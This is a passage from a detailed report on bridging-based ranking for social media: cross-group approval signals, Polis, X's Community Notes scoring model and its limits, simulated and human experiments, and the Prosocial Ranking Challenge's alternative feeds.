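Ovadya and Thorburn use *signal* to mean any number that stands in for trust when a platform ranks posts. The most widely used signal is approval from opposed groups, according to their Nieman Lab article *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023). Facebook has tested this signal for ranking comments.

To calculate this signal, a platform first works out who usually disagrees with whom. It can use people's past reactions to place them on a map, with people who like the same posts close together. It then divides the map into groups or, as Community Notes does, places people on a continuous scale. Posts score highly if people far apart on the map approve of them. The method doesn't need to analyze the content, so it works for videos and in any language. But a new post has no reactions, so the platform has to predict them or wait.

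A classifier that detects bridging qualities in text avoids the wait because it can score a new post immediately. It is trained on sample comments that people have labeled for qualities such as empathy and reasoning, or for warning signs such as blaming a whole group for what one member did. But Ovadya points out that software often works worst in the local languages of the regions where harmful ranking does the most damage. The classifier might also score a politely worded insult above a blunt but fair complaint.

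The third kind of signal is a post's predicted effect on relations between groups. A platform could ask a few users to rate the political parties on a feeling thermometer, record which posts they had just seen, and train a model to predict which posts lead to warmer ratings. This signal comes closest to the goal, but the effects of single posts are hard to detect. If a post raised its readers' ratings by half a degree, and ratings had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the platform would have to compare about 39,000 people who saw the post with as many who didn't to detect the effect reliably. It would therefore need to learn from whole categories of posts.

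It would also have to choose the right survey question. *Bridging Systems* cites a study in which an intervention made people less hostile towards the opposing party but more supportive of partisan violence. A model trained only on thermometer ratings would score that intervention as a success.

### How the choice of divide changes the winner

In this invented example, 200 people see three posts. Half the people lean left and half lean right, and each side is split equally between the city and the countryside. The last three rows give the lowest approval rate among the groups compared.

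| | Joke about the right's leader | Plan to move money from rural roads to city buses | Comparison of both parties' hospital plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes: left, city (50 people) | 48 | 40 | 20 |
| Likes: left, countryside (50) | 47 | 8 | 22 |
| Likes: right, city (50) | 3 | 38 | 18 |
| Likes: right, countryside (50) | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| **Total likes** | **100** | 93 | 80 |
| **Left and right compared** | 5% | **45%** | 38% |
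| **City and countryside compared** | **49%** | 15% | 38% |
| **All four groups compared** | 4% | 14% | **36%** |

The joke gets the most likes, even though almost nobody on the right approves of it. If the platform compares the two political sides, the bus plan comes first because city dwellers on both sides like it. If the platform compares city and countryside, the joke comes first again because people who lean left live in both. The hospital comparison, which has the fewest likes of the three, comes first only when all four groups count separately.

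Ranking by approval across divides requires somebody to decide which divides matter. Software can find groups from people's reactions, but *Bridging Systems* warns that it might pick out a harmless difference, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. Adding more groups doesn't fully solve this, because each new group can lower the ranking of a post that all the others like.

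### Polis and public consultations

Governments were already using the idea in public consultations when Ovadya proposed it for feeds. The best-known example is Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used to inform its digital policy. Participants write short statements about one issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. Polis shows statements one at a time, selecting those whose votes should reveal the most about how opinions divide.

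*Bridging Systems* describes how Polis turns the votes into a ranking. Polis records them as 1, −1 or 0 in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together. A clustering algorithm sorts the people into two to five groups, whichever number fits the votes best. Everyone sees the same results, with the statements that have the most agreement across groups displayed most prominently. This encourages participants to write new versions that might win wider support.

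YourView, an Australian site that ran before the 2013 federal election, used similar reasoning to rate its participants. Participants gained credibility when others who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments, and support from credible opponents counted for more. For each policy proposal, the site published the percentage of participants in favour and a second figure that gave more weight to the most credible participants.

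A feed has much poorer data than a consultation. Polis participants come to discuss one question, and they say explicitly when they disagree. Most feed users never react to most posts, so a missing like could mean that the person disapproved, didn't care or never saw the post.

### Tests on simulated users

*Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) tested bridging on 500 artificial users. The researchers based each user on a real respondent to a US election survey and used the language model GPT-3.5 to write its posts and choose its likes. The simulation covered roughly one day in July 2020. They compared three feeds and measured interactions across party lines on an index from −1 to 1, which this report converts to approximate percentages.

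| | Most engagement, followed accounts only | Most engagement, all accounts | Most likes from the party opposed to the author's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Comments that crossed party lines | 6% | 15% | 67% |
| Likes that crossed party lines | 2% | 11% | 41% |

Opening the feed to all accounts increased contact between the parties but also made the conversation more toxic. The bridging feed had far more contact and the least toxicity. Some of the extra contact was built in, because the feed promoted posts that users from the other party had already liked. The low toxicity is more informative, but only an automated tool rated the conversations, and Törnberg and colleagues warn that language models tend to be more polite than real users.

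*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a longer simulation in which 500 artificial users also chose whom to follow. Each timeline contained five posts from followed accounts and five from others. In the bridging version, a text classifier chose the posts from other accounts for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. On average, about 13 per cent of follows crossed party lines, up from about 8 per cent with the ordinary feed. The gain was modest, and one of the five runs with the ordinary feed also reached 13 per cent.

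The bridging feed also weakened the already slight tendency for strongly partisan users to attract more followers and reposts. Attention became a little more concentrated because the classifier kept selecting from a narrow set of high-scoring posts. Simply promoting posts by opposing partisans had little effect on any outcome, which is consistent with the weak results of the source-diversity experiments.

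Larooij and Törnberg consider their results an upper limit, since they made each change more extreme than a company would. That holds only if the artificial users respond to posts as people do. Li and colleagues compared their simulation with human data only for added news, not for bridging. The two bridging simulations used different signals, and only the second let follower networks grow, so its weaker result doesn't refute the first.

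### A laboratory test with people

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, ran their experiment with human participants. First, 497 people in the United States voted on short arguments about six topics, with twelve arguments per topic. Another 995 people then saw three arguments on each topic and rated their own beliefs from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned them to five feeds, which chose the three arguments differently:

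- *Bridging* chose arguments with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- *Personalised engagement* chose those with the most upvotes from the participant's own political side.
- *General engagement* chose those with the most upvotes and downvotes in total.
- *Intelligence-based ranking* chose arguments that the other side had upvoted and the participant's own side had often passed over.
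- *Random* chose any three.

Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. To test whether views on these had converged, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 from each condition and compared them. The groups that had seen the bridging feed converged more than the personalised-engagement groups in 65 per cent of comparisons. But they converged more in only 38 per cent of comparisons with general engagement, 35 per cent with random choice and 33 per cent with intelligence-based ranking.

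Burton and colleagues call this partial support for bridging, because they had decided in advance that beating any one of the other feeds would count. The 2026 version of *Simple changes to content curation algorithms*, published at the human–computer interaction conference CHI, reaches the same conclusion. That conclusion is generous, given that three randomly chosen arguments usually did better. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because the thousands of simulated groups reused answers from only about 200 participants per feed.

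The scoring rule may partly explain this result. It rewards balance regardless of an argument's popularity, so an argument with five upvotes from each side would rank above one with 90 from one side and 70 from the other. The lowest-approval rule would reverse that order. The experiment also measured whether opinions converged, which Ovadya and Thorburn say is not the aim of bridging, but did not measure whether people trusted or understood the other side any better.

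The clearest result was that personalised engagement led to less agreement than any other feed, even though participants upvoted its arguments most and rated them the most insightful. It also did worst on the three topics with a correct answer, which asked people to predict events such as a fall in the stock market. A bridging feed could lose users if they miss the arguments they enjoy. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) quotes Lorenz-Spreen as saying that an algorithm that improves discussion has little value if people leave the platform. The experiment couldn't test whether users would leave, because it had only three arguments per topic and gave participants no chance to choose another service. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge instead changed people's own feeds over several months.

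### Bland posts and unrepresented groups

Ovadya and Thorburn accept that puppy videos could raise cross-group approval without improving political discussion, since people of all political views like puppies. They suggest adding signals that favour deeper content. A platform could also apply bridging only to political posts, so that arguments about immigration would compete with each other and not with puppy videos, but it would then have to decide which posts are political.

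Another worry is that bridging will favour the majority. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that cross-group approval differs from majority approval. If 90 per cent of users belong to one group and all of them like a post, the post still scores zero under the lowest-approval rule if everyone in the other group rejects it. But this protects a minority only if the system identifies it as a group. The rule also means that a post that matters mainly to the 10 per cent needs approval from the 90 per cent.

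*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example in which twelve people, in two groups of six, vote on five comments, and the system must show three. At least four people in the first group like comment 1, and at least four in the second like comment 2, but neither comment has any support in the other group. The same two people, one from each group, are the only supporters of comments 3, 4 and 5. The lowest-approval rule gives comments 1 and 2 a score of zero and the others one-sixth. The system therefore shows comments 3, 4 and 5, and ten of the twelve people see nothing they approve of.

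The system could avoid this by guaranteeing a place to any large enough group that agrees on a comment. In the example, comments 1 and 2 would take two of the three places, and the list's bridging score would fall. *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) studies the same conflict in votes on which public projects to fund. It proves that deciding whether a selection can reach given levels of both bridging and representation is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A platform could use an approximate answer, but it would still have to decide how much bridging to give up.

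### Protest and dissent

Bridging could also hold back people who have good reason to be divisive. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) asks whether climate campaigners should have to soften their message to reach an audience. He argues that extreme positions are sometimes necessary for society to progress, and that a system optimised for agreement may come to treat dissent as a fault.

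*Bridging Systems* concedes much of this. It notes that even destructive conflict may drive social change, and that some people think certain divides should not be bridged at all, such as those with groups that reject human rights. It adds that left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, in which case an attack on that minority would get a high bridging score. The paper therefore says bridging may need extra constraints.

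They respond to the worry about dissent by saying that approval doesn't require agreement. Someone may appreciate an opponent's honest account of why they are protesting. People can make this distinction, but a like button doesn't record it, and many users will like only what they agree with. In Burton and colleagues' experiment, people upvoted 57 per cent of arguments that matched their views and 24 per cent of those that didn't. So people do sometimes approve across divides, but a movement with an unpopular cause would start at a disadvantage.

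The damage depends on how a platform uses the score. If it ranked only by cross-group approval, a protest movement that one side rejected would almost disappear from the feed. If it used bridging only to choose recommended posts, the movement's followers would still see its messages, but reaching new people would be harder.

Supporters of bridging often cite citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people discuss an issue for several days and work out their own opinions. Clyde's deeper objection is that a feed that selects agreeable posts gives its readers the result without the discussion, and changing the formula can't fix this. Ovadya could reply that the current feed doesn't provide that discussion either, but this defends bridging only as an improvement on engagement ranking, not as a substitute for deliberation.

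### Who decides, and who could cheat

Whoever chooses the divides and sets the weight on bridging has some power over political speech. Ovadya argues that such power is unavoidable, because chronological and engagement-based feeds also favour some speakers over others. He proposes leaving the choice to randomly selected citizens, who would first hear from experts and interested parties. He doesn't fully trust companies or elected politicians with it, since both could use ranking to protect their own interests.

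This would make the decision more legitimate, but Ovadya also wants platforms to adopt bridging by default without waiting for such assemblies. He argues that no assembly approved engagement ranking either, so it has no better claim to be the starting point. That is a fair argument against treating the present system as neutral, but it doesn't give a company permission to decide which political divides to reduce. The technology that identifies the posts most likely to bring groups together could also be used to find those most likely to drive them apart.

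Outsiders could manipulate the scores too. Suppose 95 of 100 people on the left like a post and 5 of 100 on the right do, so its lowest approval rate is 5 per cent. If someone adds 50 fake accounts that pass as right-leaning and like the post, approval on the right jumps to 37 per cent. The same accounts could reduce a rival post's approval on the right from 60 to 40 per cent by not liking it.

The fake accounts would first need a history of reactions that placed them on the right, which makes the attack slower than buying likes. Ovadya and Thorburn don't know whether bridging would be easier or harder to manipulate overall than current ranking. Real authors could also learn to write "bridging-bait", posts that win approval from both sides without increasing trust. A platform could check for this by regularly surveying people about the other side after they had seen high-scoring posts. It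 could then give approval less weight if approval was no longer associated with greater trust.

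## Community Notes: cross-divide approval in use

On X, users write and rate Community Notes, and a note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is the largest use of a bridging algorithm so far, but the algorithm only selects notes and doesn't change the order of posts in the feed.

Twitter launched Community Notes as Birdwatch in January 2021. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. They rate notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm treats as 1, 0.5 and 0. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can study this algorithm far more closely than they can most feeds.

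### How the algorithm scores a note

An early version of Birdwatch showed notes that at least 84 per cent of raters found helpful. A note could pass that test by pleasing one large group. Twitter's researchers replaced it with a model, described in *Birdwatch*, that predicts every rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- *μ* is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
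- *i_u* is the rater's intercept, which measures how generous that person is.
- *f_u* and *f_n* are factors, the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- *i_n* is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain. This is the note's score.

The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all of these numbers until they fit the ratings, which places people who rate notes alike close together. The quantity it minimises is:

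Σ(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts, including μ) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The penalties keep a handful of ratings from moving the model's estimates very far. If left-leaning raters like a note, the model can fit their ratings with either a left-leaning factor or a high intercept. The penalty on intercepts is five times as large, so the model uses the factor. A high intercept improves the fit enough to outweigh its penalty only when people with different viewpoints like the note.

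The invented example below shows the effect on three notes with 40 ratings each. For simplicity, it fixes μ + i_u at 0.2 for every rater, and f_u at 1 for raters on the left and −1 for those on the right. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the intercept penalty in X's current code has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that show no special approval, so the example uses penalties of 9 for the intercept and 1.8 for the factor.

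| | One-sided note | Partisan note | Broad note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 40 of 40 | 32 of 32 | 16 of 20 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | No ratings | 0 of 8 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall share of "helpful" ratings | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Note factor | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0 |
| **Note intercept** | **0.13** | **0.24** | **0.49** |

A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear, so only the broad note qualifies. The partisan note has as many "helpful" ratings, but in the model, the raters' politics account for much of that support. The old 84 per cent rule would have shown only the one-sided note.

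The heavier penalty on intercepts affects the one-sided note most. If the intercept penalty were also 1.8, that note would score 0.39 and nearly qualify. Extra support from the same side would hardly raise its score. With 80 "helpful" ratings from the left, it would still score 0.13.

The penalty also makes the system wait for more ratings. With ten ratings and the same level of approval, the broad note would score 0.32, and it would need about 18 ratings to reach the threshold.

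### What X has added since 2022

The 2022 version labelled notes that scored −0.08 or less "not helpful" and those between −0.08 and 0.40 as needing more ratings. It also excluded raters whose early ratings matched a note's provisional result less than 66 per cent of the time, then recalculated all the scores. Together with a similar check on authors, this removed about half of the raters. The filter keeps out careless or hostile raters, but it also excludes some honest dissenters and gives the remaining raters a reason to vote for the result they expect.

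The 0.40 threshold was still in use in November 2026, according to Laprevotte. X has added a rule that the note's factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5, which the partisan note in the example would narrowly fail. "Helpful" ratings must also outnumber "not helpful" ones by a minimum margin. X recalculates the scores every hour and waits a further 30 to 60 minutes before showing a successful note. The note can still disappear if later ratings lower its score, but its status locks two weeks after it is created.

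X now runs several versions of the model, including some for particular topics and groups of raters. In late 2025, it added a "Gaussian" model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has done an initial evaluation.

### What notes do to readers

Twitter's researchers surveyed users who weren't Birdwatch contributors about the selected notes. Although the notes were chosen for broad appeal, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to find them helpful. In April 2022, 78 per cent of Democrats, 53 per cent of independents and 48 per cent of Republicans found them at least somewhat helpful.

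An earlier survey compared the model with the 84 per cent rule. Among Republicans, 47 per cent found the model's notes helpful, compared with 35 per cent for the old rule. Among Democrats, the figures were 75 and 71 per cent. This suggests the model broadened the notes' appeal, but the margin of error on the 47 per cent was about 12 points.

In the April survey, people who saw a note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading claim, with no significant difference between the parties. But the notes had no detectable effect on whether people called the tweet accurate. The researchers suspect that some readers accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth.

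Twitter also ran an A/B test from July to September 2022. People who could see the notes retweeted the annotated tweets 28 to 30 per cent less often than people who couldn't, and liked them 28 to 34 per cent less often. Later studies cited by Laprevotte found that notes reduced reposts of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. The later figures may be higher partly because preventing one repost also prevents the reposts it would have led to. Twitter's test also misidentified some of the people who had seen a note, which would have made the notes' effect look smaller.

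The notes seem reliable on at least one difficult subject. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Twitter's tests measured beliefs and sharing but not hostility between the parties, so they don't show whether the notes achieve the main aim of bridging.

### Most notes never appear

Laprevotte's test data contains 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. X published 91,670 of them, about 11 per cent. On average, a published note appears 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte cites studies which found that a post had already received roughly 80 per cent of its engagement by the time its note became visible. If a note halves the reposts that come after it, it prevents only about a tenth of the post's total reposts. This helps explain why another study found that introducing Community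 Notes did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

Professional fact-checkers can be even slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median institutional fact-check came four days after the misleading story first appeared.

In July 2026, X was working on alerts for users who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later received a note, according to Mehrotra (2026), in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*. These alerts could reach some of the people who saw the post before the note appeared. An alert might correct a user's false belief, but by then their repost has already reached other people.

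Many notes remain unpublished because too few people rate them. Laprevotte identified 529,847 unpublished notes that met all of the main model's conditions except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have met the threshold too without the penalty for having few ratings. In principle, these notes only needed more ratings of the same kind. But 69 per cent of those at least 180 days old had received no ratings from qualified contributors after the third day.

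Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence that was enough to publish five earlier notes. The comparison covers eight measures, including the support, opposition and number of ratings from each side. The note must also be able to withstand one additional strongly negative rating.

Adding this rule to X's existing ones would have led it to publish 39 per cent more notes. Notes that qualified under both systems would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier. To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people X had shown notes to at random. About 86 per cent of their ratings of the extra notes were "helpful" rather than "not helpful", compared with 91 per cent for X's published notes. That seems a modest loss of quality for many more notes, but 0.9 hours is small compared with a 26-hour delay.

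A shortage of raters also affects smaller languages. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, about half the global figure. X published 7.8 per cent of them, compared with 10.9 per cent of notes worldwide. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.7 per cent. Of the ten language groups examined, only Hindi remained below the global rate after this adjustment.

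### Silence on contested subjects

Some subjects are much easier to agree on than others. In Andreou and Sirivianos' data, X published 27 per cent of notes about scams, but only 7.4 per cent of those about elections, 6.7 per cent about immigration and 6.3 per cent about Israel and Gaza. Readers therefore see few corrections where political disagreement is strongest. These low rates don't prove that the algorithm is rejecting good notes, because people may write more opinionated notes on these subjects.

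NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that 93.1 per cent of the false claims it examined on X before the November 2026 midterm elections had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). A missing note may make a false claim more believable. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without one.

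The researchers who designed Birdwatch foresaw the problem and warned that an algorithm that depends on agreement might work well only on trivial subjects. At the time, they were finding good notes on contentious topics too.

X may also leave some notes unshown because it represents all disagreement on one scale. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with two factors per person instead of one. The first factor corresponded roughly to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine were at its extremes. Two conservatives may disagree about whether to believe a health agency, for example, and a left–right scale can't show that a note has persuaded both of them.

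To check whether the second factor was real, the researchers tested the model on ratings not used to fit it. One factor reduced the typical prediction error from 0.377 to 0.309, a second reduced it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference. They also estimated raters' positions after excluding notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, and those positions still helped predict how the same people rated notes on both subjects. This shows that the second factor reflects a lasting difference between raters, although "trust in institutions" is only one interpretation of it.

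The researchers then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left and right. X published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most disagreement on it. The missing scale doesn't fully explain this gap, because these divisive notes had low intercepts even in the two-factor model, so X would still have rejected them under its present threshold.

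If X added a second scale and required agreement across both divides, it would publish even fewer notes on contested claims. It would publish more if agreement across either divide were enough, but many people would distrust some of those notes.

### Coordinated raters

Blocking a note is easier than getting one published, because a note that falls short of the threshold doesn't appear. In the worked example, a broad note with 18 ratings scores 0.40. One more "not helpful" rating would lower its score to 0.38 and hide the note.

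Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a possible case of coordinated rating. A note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The appeal may not have caused this, since ordinary raters might also have turned against the note. But the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

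Laprevotte tested how many notes a few established accounts could influence. Under X's current rules, a single account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4 per cent of their targets published. Adding the proposed rule would reduce the share suppressed to 5.6 per cent but raise the share published to 17.7 per cent. It would therefore protect good notes better but let more bad ones through. A platform has to decide which mistake is worse, and Twitter's researchers chose to miss good notes rather than show poor ones.

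Patient attackers can also get around the bridging requirement. Laprevotte cites research on accounts that establish themselves on opposite sides and then pretend to agree. Publishing the code and data makes such attacks easier to plan but also easier for outsiders to detect.

A small group can have a lot of influence even without cheating. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a minority of contributors cast most of the ratings. Most notes (71 per cent) were also on the same side of the left–right scale as their author. If the most active raters differ from other users, the algorithm may find agreement that ordinary readers don't share.

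### Meta, TikTok and AI writers

In 2025, Meta adopted a version of X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Under a rule similar to X's, contributors who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful. Notes must link to a source and don't reduce a post's reach, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. YouTube and TikTok have run pilots of similar features.

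Outsiders know much less about these systems. A public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives second-hand figures of more than 250,000 contributors at Meta and 80,000 at TikTok. Neither company publishes data that researchers could use to check these figures. According to a 2026 assessment by the same board, cited by Laprevotte, Meta had published only 6 per cent of proposed notes, and its system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

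Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that Meta now publishes an average of 240 notes a day. In Laprevotte's data, X published about 310 a day. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 of Meta's notes from the month before the midterm elections and used an AI model to sort them. About a quarter concerned US politics, including some that corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. But many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact, so a note that raters agree is helpful may still be one the post didn't need.

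By November 2026, Meta had also begun expanding the programme to Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It had promised to share data comparable to X's, but its public dashboard showed only about 40 recent notes, and the company declined to comment on its plans.

The supply of notes on X is growing because AI systems now write them, which X has allowed since July 2025. Human contributors rate these notes like any others. Eight AI bots write half of X's notes, according to a headline listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. AI can draft a correction soon after a false claim appears, but the note still has to wait for people to rate it.

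AI also changes the risks, because a bot can repeat on hundreds of posts a mistake that a human contributor might make in one note. Its developers can also learn from past ratings which wording wins approval from both sides, whether or not it makes a note more accurate. Laprevotte cites evidence that people whose first note is published are far more likely to write again. If bots write most of the published notes, fewer people may stay involved, though the system still depends on human raters.

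### What it would take to rank a feed this way

The formula behind Community Notes could rank ordinary posts. Most recommenders built on this kind of model use the product f_u × f_n to find items that match the user's viewpoint. Community Notes ignores that product when it scores a note and uses only the intercept. A feed could combine the two:

post score = i_n + w × f_u × f_n

Here w determines how much the user's own viewpoint counts. Suppose the partisan and broad notes in the worked example were posts shown to a reader on the left. If w were 1, the partisan post would rank first, with a score of 0.75 against 0.49. If w were 0, the broad post would rank first, with 0.49 against 0.24. The order would switch when w is about 0.49. A platform could introduce bridging gradually by lowering w.

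Getting the ratings is the harder problem. Community Notes asks contributors directly whether a note is helpful, and they can say no, whereas users of a feed mostly either like a post or don't respond. A platform would need to ask some users a clearer question about ordinary posts.

It would also need answers from people on both sides. Contributors find most of the notes they rate while using Twitter normally, so they mainly see notes on posts that their own feed selected. A post by a left-wing activist may reach hardly anyone on the right, so the algorithm can't estimate whether the right would approve. To find out, the platform would have to show some posts to people who normally wouldn't see them, and some of those people would dislike seeing them.

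Speed is another obstacle, because a new post can't wait a day for enough ratings the way a note can. The platform could predict the intercept of new posts from posts that already have many ratings, much as Facebook predicts survey answers. The predictions would be least reliable for new authors and breaking news, where there is little past data.

Community Notes shows nothing when the evidence is weak, and nine out of ten notes never appear, but a feed always has to show something. Requiring the same level of proof would leave the feed nearly empty, while accepting weaker evidence would lead to more of the mistakes the threshold is meant to prevent. One compromise would be to apply the bridging score only to posts recommended from strangers.

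In mid-2025, X took a first step towards using the method on ordinary posts with a pilot that asked some Community Notes contributors to rate posts that had received early likes from people with different views. They could choose answers such as "it makes a meaningful point", "it's funny" or "it doesn't interest me", according to Engadget's *X tests... centrism*. Unlike an ordinary like, these answers distinguish between reasons for liking a post. X said it would use them to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts with broad appeal.

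Social Media Today reported that the ratings did not affect a post's reach during the pilot, but X said it might later use them to highlight such posts. In May 2026, X's main feed model predicted fifteen actions, none of which concerned approval by people who usually disagree.

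## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: five alternative feeds tested for six months

Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election. They tested five feeds, four of them designed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. On average, the feeds reduced affective polarization very slightly and made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse.

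### From a contest to a browser extension

In January 2024, Stray and colleagues announced a contest for new ranking algorithms, with $60,000 in prizes. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each entry needed a plausible theory of how it would change people's attitudes, knowledge or well-being, and had to be unobtrusive enough that people wouldn't quit the study. A panel of academics chose three winners, and the organisers added two feeds that used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw helped pay for those two feeds, and some of its staff co-authored the results.

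More than 250,000 people started a screening survey for Chrome users who did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer, but only 17,095 installed the extension. The researchers analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Those who left in the first week can't have done so because of the new ranking, which started at least 14 days after sign-up. About 62 per cent of the final sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

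When someone opened a feed, the extension collected the first 50 or so posts that the platform had selected and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server changed the list and returned it after half a second. It also received the control group's posts but returned them unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. Unlike earlier extensions, this one could also add posts that the platform hadn't selected.

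The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The two Jigsaw feeds began on 6 September, but software delays held up the other three until early October on X and Reddit and until 21 October on Facebook. The researchers surveyed people when they signed up, in the week before the election on 5 November, and again in mid-January. By the last survey, people had used the Jigsaw feeds for about four months and the others for about three.

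### Two feeds that scored the tone of a post

Jigsaw's software reads a post and estimates how likely it is to have certain qualities. *Uprank Bridging* ranked posts and comments by the average of six:

- *Reasoning* means making specific or well-argued points without disrespect.
- *Curiosity* means asking questions to understand a person or topic better.
- *Compassion* means showing concern for other people's feelings.
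- *Respect* means showing appreciation of others or accepting that their view is valid.
- *Affinity* means referring to shared interests or outlooks.
- *Personal story* means supporting a point with an experience.

*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how seven American raters labelled 11,973 comments from news sites for qualities such as curiosity and compassion, after discussing and refining the definitions together. The discussions mattered because people often disagree about what counts as curious or compassionate. In a pilot study, online workers labelled posts alone, and their agreement was only 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the quality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

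The second feed, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, subtracted points for hostile and manipulative language:

score = B − ½M − ½T

B is the average of the six bridging qualities. M is the average of the scores for fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combination of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (portraying people as inferior or as outsiders). T is the average of the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

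In an invented example, a well-argued but furious post about a senator has a B of 0.45, an M of 0.40 and a T of 0.30, while a short story about a helpful neighbour has 0.35, 0.04 and 0.02. The first feed would rank the senator post higher (0.45 against 0.35), and the second would rank the neighbour story higher (0.32 against 0.10). Both feeds moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50.

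Neither feed used people's reactions, so a post could rank highly even if only one side liked it. The scores also depend on how well the software recognises each quality. The researchers dropped a seventh quality, nuance, because the software mostly picked out long comments.

Jigsaw's earlier evidence for this approach was encouraging but limited. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) showed 460 American news readers mock comment sections of ten comments each. Under a political opinion piece, readers found the best-reasoned or most curious comments less hostile, more trustworthy and more interesting than the newspaper's own selection. Readers weren't significantly more likely to say they would come back. Personal stories made no significant difference under that piece, although they later counted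 for a sixth of the Uprank Bridging score.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the Perspective API, which both feeds relied on, will close on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the test with the same software, but the labelled comments are public, so other researchers can train replacements.

### Three feeds that added posts

*Diverse Approval* was the closest of the five to ranking by cross-group approval. It replaced posts about political and social issues with posts on those issues that both parties were likely to value. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed an estimate of at least 3 for both, and its chance of selection rose with the lower of the two scores. If political and social posts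 made up less than 15 per cent of someone's feed, the software added more.

The approval in this feed was therefore a language model's guess. The researchers did not systematically check these guesses against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats, so the experiment is a weak test of a feed built on actual ratings, like those in Community Notes. The replacements also came from a fixed list of sources that included news outlets, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress, whereas a platform could choose from everything its users post.

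*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that might surprise people about the two parties. Another language model, GPT-4o, looked for posts such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California, or one about a well-known liberal doubting the benefits of immigration. The idea is that people dislike their opponents partly because they imagine them to be more extreme and more alike than they are. The feed also used posts that readers disagreed with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse. The labelling software was broken from around 12 January until the 28th, so the feed showed old posts during most of the final survey.

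*Add News* left existing posts in place and inserted stories from 95 outlets with high reliability ratings, up to 15 per cent of what a person saw each day. Half of the candidate stories came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and right. The software then picked the ones closest to topics the user had already seen, without preserving the political balance, so the news a particular person saw could still lean one way.

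### A small change in attitudes

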